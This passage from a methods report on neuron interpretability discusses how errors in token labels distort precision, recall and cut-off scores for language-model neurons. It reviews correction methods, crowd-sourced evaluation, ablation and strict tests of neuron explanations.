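Here g is a prediction of the gold label from information available without hand-labelling, such as the rule, the tagger and the word itself. R is 1 if the item is in the gold sample and 0 if not, and π is the probability that it was chosen. Take a token with g = 0.3 and π = 0.1. If nobody reads it, its substitute label is 0.3. If someone reads it, the label is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if it has the property and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 if it doesn't. Averaged over the chance of being read, the substitute label equals the gold label. A token with the property gets 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, and one without it gets 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.

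The researcher can then use the substitute labels in place of gold ones. Their sum over the neuron's firings estimates the number of hits, and their sum over the whole text estimates the number of true cases. Dividing the first by the second estimates recall. Regressing the substitute labels on activation strength would show whether a token is more likely to be a past-tense verb when the neuron fires more strongly. Egami and colleagues require only that every π, the probability that a token is chosen for hand-checking, is known and above zero, so the researcher can check a much larger share of the tokens where the rule and tagger disagree than of the rest. However, the gold sample has to come from the text under study.

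No neuron study appears to have used either method so far, although both suit the problem well. Their main weakness here is that they work poorly when true cases are rare, because an estimate of recall based on only two true cases in the gold sample is of little use, even if it is unbiased.

### When the checkers are wrong

All these corrections assume that the hand-made labels are correct, and even small annotation errors can have a large effect when the property is rare. Suppose an annotator gives the wrong answer on 5 per cent of tokens. Among the unlabelled firings, the measured share of true cases falls from 0.78 to 0.75, and corrected precision from 0.90 to 0.89. Among the silent unlabelled tokens, the same annotator would mark about 5 per cent as true cases, which implies some 50,000 true cases instead of 400 and lowers the neuron's apparent recall to 0.15. Someone should therefore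 reread every token marked as a true case in that group. This takes little time, since there are few, but it won't recover cases that the first reader overlooked.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough treatment of the problem for neurons. The researchers asked crowd workers to judge descriptions of neurons in two image classifiers. Each worker saw a description and 15 images and picked the images that matched. The researchers wanted the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 images in the dataset, but labelling them all would have cost about $600 per description.

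They used weighted sampling to reduce the number of images they needed about 13-fold. They first used SigLIP, an image-recognition model that takes little compute, to predict which images contained the concept. Images with both an extreme activation and a strong SigLIP prediction were more likely to be selected. One draw in five ignored the predictions, so every image had some chance of selection. They then weighted each image by the inverse of that chance, as in the survey-style methods above.

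The workers were wrong about 23 per cent of the time, measured against the dataset's own labels. At that rate, if a concept appears in 1 per cent of 10,000 images, one worker would correctly pick 77 images and wrongly pick 2,277. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with five neurons instead of ten, reported an error rate of 13 per cent.

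More workers help, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead, starting from a 5 per cent chance that the concept is present. With an error rate of 23 per cent and three workers, the formula gives:

| Workers who say yes | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | yes | 0.66 |
| 2 of 3 | yes | 0.15 |

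Two votes out of three are therefore weak evidence for a rare concept. Using these probabilities as the labels cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together with the weighted sampling, this reduced the cost of the study of 1,000 descriptions to $2,160.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If a description is ambiguous and all three workers misread it the same way, their agreement still counts as strong evidence. Another version takes the starting probability from SigLIP's prediction for each image, which lowers the error in tests but lets SigLIP's mistakes back into the labels. For the best method of describing neurons in one of the classifiers, the average correlation was 0.12 using a majority vote and 0.18 using SigLIP's predictions, but the ranking of methods was fairly stable.

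The 23 per cent figure was itself measured against imperfect labels. The researchers treated the labels of ImageNet, the image collection used for both classifiers, as correct. They acknowledge that these labels contain errors and ambiguities, and they chose classes that seemed less ambiguous to limit the problem. Careful annotators can agree much more closely than crowd workers. Kappa was 0.40 among the workers in the validation and 0.77 among three of the paper's authors, who rated a sample of the same material.

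Many studies can afford an expert for only some of the tokens. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the substitute-label method to this case. Two ordinary coders label the gold sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the machine's. In tests on artificial data and Wikipedia comments, this lowered the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

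The expert can concentrate on tokens where the coders disagree, but also needs to check some where they agree. If both coders label "walked" in "had walked" as a simple past verb, an expert who looks only at disagreements will miss the error. Chew and Williams also define the true label as whatever the expert procedure would decide. This is probably the best definition available for "past-tense verb", and it makes the written annotation rule part of the finding.

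### Agreement between methods

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compare methods for finding the neurons that matter most for a property. They work without ground truth because, they say, nobody can practically establish which neurons are the right ones. One neuron may serve several properties, and different sets of neurons may capture the same property equally well.

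Training a classifier on the chosen neurons is a weak test of the method that chose them, as Antverg and Belinkov had warned. When Fan and colleagues tried it for parts of speech in BERT, 100 randomly chosen neurons gave an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.95 to 0.98 for neurons selected by four of the methods. So they score each method by its agreement with the others. One measure, AvgOverlap, compares a method's top neurons with those of each other method, divides the number in both lists by the number in either, and averages the results. The other, NeuronVote, compares a method's list with a combined ranking in which neurons get more votes for higher places.

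They tested six methods on three language models. In BERT, ranking neurons by the difference of class means had the highest NeuronVote score, at 0.53. A method based on normal distributions scored 0.17, and a random choice of neurons scored 0.02. Some pairs of methods with quite different mathematics shared over 60 per cent of their top neurons, so their choices are unlikely to be artifacts of one formula.

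Fan and colleagues concede that a group of similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one, and that a method that found a new set of neurons would score badly. To guard against this, they propose including many methods built on different principles.

That safeguard does not protect against label errors, because all the methods use the same labels. Given labels from the "-ed" rule, the difference of class means, the overlap between firings and labels, and a trained classifier would all tend to rank the spelling neuron R above the grammar neuron P. The better each method fits the labels, the more closely they would agree on the wrong neuron. In their study the part-of-speech labels came from a hand-checked treebank, so this risk was smaller than it would be with a rule.

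Their argument that ground truth is impractical applies to neurons but not to tokens. The question of which BERT neurons "really" represent the past tense may have no answer, but a person can usually decide whether "put" is a past-tense verb in a given sentence. Their measure can therefore also be used to compare labels. A researcher would run one method twice, with rule labels and with gold labels, and compute the overlap between the two lists of top neurons. A low overlap would show that the choice of labels had changed the finding.

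## How much label error to accept for each kind of claim

Whether rough labels are good enough depends on what the researcher goes on to claim. Checking labels by hand takes time, and a researcher who is only looking for neurons worth a closer look may not want to do it. At that early stage, there are reasonable arguments both for and against relying on rough labels.

### The case for rough labels

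Pythia 6.9B has about 524,000 neurons, too many for anyone to inspect individually. A rough rule can cut that number to a few dozen. The researcher then looks at where each of those fires, which can reveal many of the label errors.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used labels for athletes' names to find neurons for particular sports. They then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to a sport in general, including its players' names, and the supposed hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada. The labels still led to neurons worth studying, even though they described the wrong property.

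Gurnee and colleagues write that probing results don't support especially strong conclusions without "more detailed secondary analysis" of the neurons. They end the paper by encouraging curious readers to "just start looking".

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue for looking before measuring, because sciences often start out qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells in cancer research. This history supports reading examples more than it supports trusting rough scores, since the discovery of cells did not depend on a noisy count.

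### The case against

The main objection is that researchers inspect only the neurons on the shortlist. If missed labels keep a good neuron off it, careful reading later won't recover that neuron, whereas a bad neuron on the list takes only a few minutes to rule out.

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues shifted their labels by one token only after they came across a neuron that seemed to respond to a comma in the previous token. If they had not noticed it, they might have missed the whole family of previous-token neurons. They also say that their topic labels left many interpretable neurons "undiscovered and uncategorized". In a table of scores, an interpretable neuron with no matching label looks the same as a neuron with no clear meaning.

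Researchers can also end up reporting exploratory numbers as findings. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that relying on intuition about single neurons risks "illusory progress". They want researchers to use intuition as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. If a score was used to shortlist a neuron, the same score can't also test a hypothesis about it.

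These objections seem right about fixed cut-offs and about quoting shortlist scores as results, but researchers can still use rough labels to build a shortlist. They can build it twice, using two label sources that miss different cases, and inspect every neuron that scores well on either. Reading a random sample of the rejected neurons is a much weaker safeguard. If none of 50 sampled neurons responds to the past tense, up to about 6 per cent of the rejected neurons still could, which is nearly 30,000 in a model with 500,000 neurons.

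### A cut-off that no neuron can pass

Suppose a researcher labels past-tense verbs with a rule that finds 60 per cent of them and makes almost no false labels, then keeps only neurons with an apparent precision of at least 0.8. If the rule's errors are random, even a perfect neuron has an apparent precision of only 0.6, because 40 per cent of its firings are on verbs the rule missed. The cut-off therefore rejects every neuron in the model, and the researcher may conclude that the model has no past-tense neuron.

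With random errors and few false labels,

apparent precision ≤ label recall

To keep the neurons whose true precision is at least c, the researcher should therefore use

cut-off = c × label recall

The other measures have ceilings too. The table assumes that there are no false labels and that the property is rare.

| Label recall | Highest possible precision | Highest possible F1 | Highest possible correlation | Precision cut-off for a true precision of 0.8 |
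|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

In the missing-labels test by Oikarinen and colleagues, deleting half of the labels likewise cut an ideal neuron's precision from 1 to 0.5.

The formula requires an estimate of label recall, which researchers usually get by running the rule on a treebank. If the treebank has 300 past-tense verbs, the estimate for this rule would be accurate to within about 0.06. A neuron's own score also varies by chance. If the neuron fires only 100 times, its apparent precision could easily be 0.1 too low, so the cut-off should be lower for neurons that rarely fire.

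If the errors follow a pattern, some neurons can exceed the ceiling. Under the "-ed" rule, the spelling neuron R from the earlier example has an apparent precision of 1, while the grammar neuron P has 0.55. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps R and rejects P. Setting the cut-off too high can therefore fill the shortlist with neurons that miss the same cases as the rule. A cut-off of 0.44 keeps both neurons, and reading the text where each one fires will distinguish them.

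The ceilings apply to text with its natural mix of tokens. Rebalancing the sample removes most of the missed cases, so almost any decent neuron will pass.

### What each claim demands

When researchers use labels to shortlist neurons, false labels mostly waste reading time. Missed labels do more damage when the researcher uses a fixed cut-off or when the misses all fall on one kind of word. A rule that finds only half of the true cases may be good enough if the researcher ranks neurons instead of using a cut-off and knows which words the rule misses.

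Naming a neuron is a stronger claim because it rules out other names, so the labels need to distinguish between the candidates. An "-ed" rule can't show that a neuron responds to the past tense rather than the ending, because it gives the same labels for both.

Even correct labels may not help if the examples are too alike. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better descriptions, instead identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so a tagger could have labelled all those firings correctly and the name would still have been wrong. In a similar case from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Neuronpedia named a feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest firings were consistently on the word "forever".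 Both papers chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

Researchers can check a neuron's name by writing new texts that fit it and seeing whether the neuron fires. In one case, texts based on the description "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate the feature it was meant to describe. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies a related idea to image models, scoring descriptions with an activation rate that needs no ground-truth labels. But tests on generated examples favour names that are too narrow. A neuron for all verbs would fire on texts about running, so the name "running" would pass. The researcher therefore still has to read the neuron's firings on ordinary text.

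The claim that a neuron fires only on X requires labels with high recall. If label errors are random, the labels alone can't show that the neuron's precision is higher than their recall. CLAWS finds 94 per cent of ordinary past-tense verbs, so its labels can't show that 98 per cent of a neuron's firings are on those verbs. Reading the unlabelled firings solves this, as in the hand audit described earlier. The researcher should also read some labelled firings, in case the neuron and the tagger make the same mistakes. If 300 randomly chosen firings are all correct, the rate of stray firings is probably below 1 per cent.

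No sample can establish that a neuron fires only on one kind of text, without exception. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French text that also fires on French names in other languages. They point out that ruling out rare triggers would require deciding what counts as French and then searching text where little French is expected. A claim about a stated rate on a stated kind of text is much easier to defend. It may also be more useful for showing that a neuron isn't polysemantic, which is why "Towards Monosemanticity" put specificity first.

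For the claim "fires on every X", false labels are harmful because the neuron is counted as missing an X when it doesn't fire on a mislabelled word. Missed labels can be just as harmful if they fall on words where the neuron doesn't fire, because they hide its real misses. This claim therefore needs gold labels, which are practical for a common property. At the rate in UCREL's hand-checked sample, a treebank of 250,000 words would contain about 10,000 past-tense verbs. The researcher should report recall separately for regular verbs, irregular verbs and verbs like "put", because an average can hide complete failure on a small group.

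Counting neurons by layer or model size requires a cut-off score, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the best neurons in layer 3 have a true precision of 0.9 and those in layer 9 have 0.8. A rule that finds 60 per cent of cases gives them apparent precisions of 0.54 and 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the researcher would count the best neurons in layer 3 and none in layer 9. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that comparing model sizes is also difficult because larger models may represent more specific properties. Labels that suit a small model may therefore be too broad for a large one, and the count could fall even though the large model represents the property in more detail.

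A comparison of two methods can remain valid despite a lot of label error if the errors affect both methods equally. For recall, the only tokens that matter are those on which one method's neuron fires and the other's doesn't. If both fire on the same 8,500 past-tense verbs, a wrong label on any of those verbs changes both scores by the same amount. Researchers can therefore concentrate their hand-checking on the tokens where only one of the neurons fires.

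*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features with ordinary neurons on five datasets labelled by concept. It measured how far apart a unit's activations were for different concepts, and the features separated the concepts better than the neurons did. Random label errors would reduce the measured separation for both kinds of unit, so they probably didn't create the features' advantage. Patterned errors could have created it if one kind of unit followed the labelling mistakes more closely than the other, but the abstract doesn't show whether that happened.

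The table summarizes these requirements. For an exact property such as "contains a digit", a correctly written rule is the best source of labels for every kind of claim.

| Claim | Label error that ruins it | Preferred source | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | missed labels on one kind of word | two rough sources that miss different cases | estimate label recall and scale the cut-off |
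| Name for a neuron | errors that make rival names look the same | labels for each rival name | test examples that fit one name and not the other |
| "Fires only on X" | missed labels, and false labels the neuron shares | tagger plus hand-checking | read at least 100 unlabelled firings and some labelled ones |
| "Fires on every X" | false labels, and missed labels where the neuron is silent | gold | report recall for each kind of word |
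| Counts by layer or model size | errors that affect layers or models differently | gold | repeat the count with several cut-offs |
| Comparison of two methods | errors that favour one method | gold | read tokens on which the methods disagree |

### Evidence that relies less on token labels

A researcher can also study a neuron's effect on the model's output without using labelled text. Each neuron has a vector of output weights, which it adds to the model's running state in proportion to its activation. Multiplying that vector by the matrix that converts the final state into token scores shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

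In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most tokens with capital letters and lowered those of most lowercase tokens, as expected just before a new sentence. But the lowercase tokens they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, a role that labels for the ends of sentences would not have revealed.

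Labels are useful again when there are many neurons to sort, but they apply to vocabulary entries rather than words in context. Exact rules work well for such entries. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are probably years. Grammatical labels are harder to assign, because "put" on its own could be past or present tense.

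They also counted such neurons by layer without labels. A neuron that strongly affects a small set of tokens has an unusual distribution of effects across the vocabulary, and the skew of that distribution shows whether the neuron mainly raises or lowers scores. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become more common after about the middle of the model, but neurons that lower them outnumber these near the end. The pattern was the same in all five GPT-2 models and much the same in five Pythia models.

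A neuron's effect on token scores can be the opposite of what its firing suggests. The neurons that lower the scores of years fire far more often when the next token is a year. The method also measures only a neuron's direct effect on token scores. One neuron in the last layer had almost no direct effect but still made the model less certain of its predictions by changing how the model rescales its final state.

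Ablating a neuron, or switching it off, measures its whole effect. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron's activation to zero on every token and measured the change in loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in the 70M model but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9B model. Loss on other languages barely changed.

The neuron in the larger model may detect French just as well despite its smaller effect. The 70M model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9B model has more than 40 times as many, so other neurons in the larger model may also detect French. The GPT-2 study found many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and notes that such redundancy complicates ablation. A small effect is therefore hard to interpret, although a large one is good evidence that a neuron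 matters.

Ablation still uses labels, because someone has to sort the texts into French and other languages. But labelling whole documents by language is easier than labelling tokens by tense, and a few mistakes barely change the result. If 5 per cent of the "French" texts were in another language, the 8 per cent rise would appear as 7.6 per cent.

Labels matter more when they also determine whether the intervention worked. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, retested a claim that a few neurons detect and influence hallucination, which is when a model makes up an answer. They had the model answer each question ten times and checked the answers with a string-matching rule. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers matched and "hallucinated" if none did, and dropped the rest.

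The neurons in Gemma 3 4B predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.81 on trivia questions, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions. Dropping the intermediate cases probably made the labels easier to predict. Switching off nine neurons lowered accuracy on the trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to their stricter labels, which left fewer training examples. They used the same kind of rule to judge the answers after the intervention, so a correct answer in unexpected words could count as wrong both in the labels and in the measured accuracy.

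They also found that these were not the only neurons that could have done the job. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum standard for claims about where a behaviour is located:

- look for unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones
- repeat the selection on resampled data
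- repeat it with a different type of probe
- compare interventions with random neurons from the same layers
- repeat the study on other datasets and models

These five checks are sensible, but none tests whether the labels are correct. A study could pass all five with a rule that makes the same mistake everywhere, so it would also need to check the labels.

### Written explanations as strict claims

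A written explanation of a neuron can be treated as a hint or as a claim about every token. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took the second, stricter view in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Bills and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

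One test checked whether a neuron fires on everything its explanation covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases for the explanation and put each one in a sentence. Another test checked whether the neuron fires on nothing else. It used strings from a large body of text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them.

They also checked their labels and found that more than 95 per cent of the sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles poorly because it has no direct access to the letters in a token. They used regular expressions for explanations about spelling and removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

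On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the strings their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the strings on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. This report uses the terms the other way round, so the neurons had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons.

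Label error can't explain scores this low. Even if 5 per cent of the test strings had been invalid, correcting them would only have raised the 0.64 to about 0.67. The 0.50 is a less certain measure of ordinary behaviour, because it depends on how many sentences of each kind the test set contained. The researchers also counted any activation above zero as a firing, which is a demanding standard for explanations based mainly on strong activations.

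The errors were often informative. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. In a manual check of 100 explanations whose neurons also fired on text the explanation didn't cover, at least six neurons fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. One of these explanations described small or minor changes, but the neuron responded about as strongly to big ones.

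The high original scores came from only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". If 0.1 per cent of passages contain "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that one of the five random passages does, so the mistake almost never affects the score. Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. Some of that weakness is expected because all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

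Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour. For verb tense, they used sentences such as "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also", which the model should continue with "played". They replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from a different sentence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen because they fired on relevant strings and not on others did far better. This is encouraging for studies that use token labels, but the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

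Later work mostly supports their criticism of the original scores. Oikarinen and colleagues traced the gap between those scores and the low F1 to the same sampling method, which rarely penalises an explanation for being too broad. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still uses this method, checking each explanation on ten top activations and 15 random tokens. If a property occurs once in 1,000 tokens, 15 random tokens have only a 1.5 per cent chance of including it.

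Other results give some reason to think explanations can work. A feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions did not activate on texts written from that description. *SAEExplainer* narrowed the description to the programming language Dart, and the feature activated strongly on texts written from the new version. In that case, at least, the problem was the description rather than the feature.

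The choice of unit also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random sparse-autoencoder features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average. The features' activations also scored as more specific on an automated rubric. Good explanations of features might therefore do better on a strict test than Huang and colleagues found for neurons, but the two papers don't report comparable tests.

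Some explanations are too vague to test strictly. One in the GPT-2 XL collection is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. More than 30 per cent of the explanations in that collection contain the phrase "related to".

### What a paper should report about its labels

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that interpretability papers state what they are estimating, under which assumptions, with how much uncertainty, and which alternative explanations the result rules out. For a study that uses token labels, that means reporting:

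- the definition of the property, including borderline cases such as participles
- the rule itself, or the tagger or model and its version, and how word labels were matched to tokens
- label recall and precision for that property, measured on similar text, with the number of tokens checked
- the kinds of words on which the labels fail most often
- the share of labelled tokens in the original text and in the sample, and how the unlabelled tokens were chosen
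- the firing threshold, the formulas for precision and recall, and the number of tokens in each combination of label and firing
- how many neurons and labels the researchers tried, and any cut-off they used
- scores before and after correction for label error, with intervals, on text that played no part in choosing the neuron
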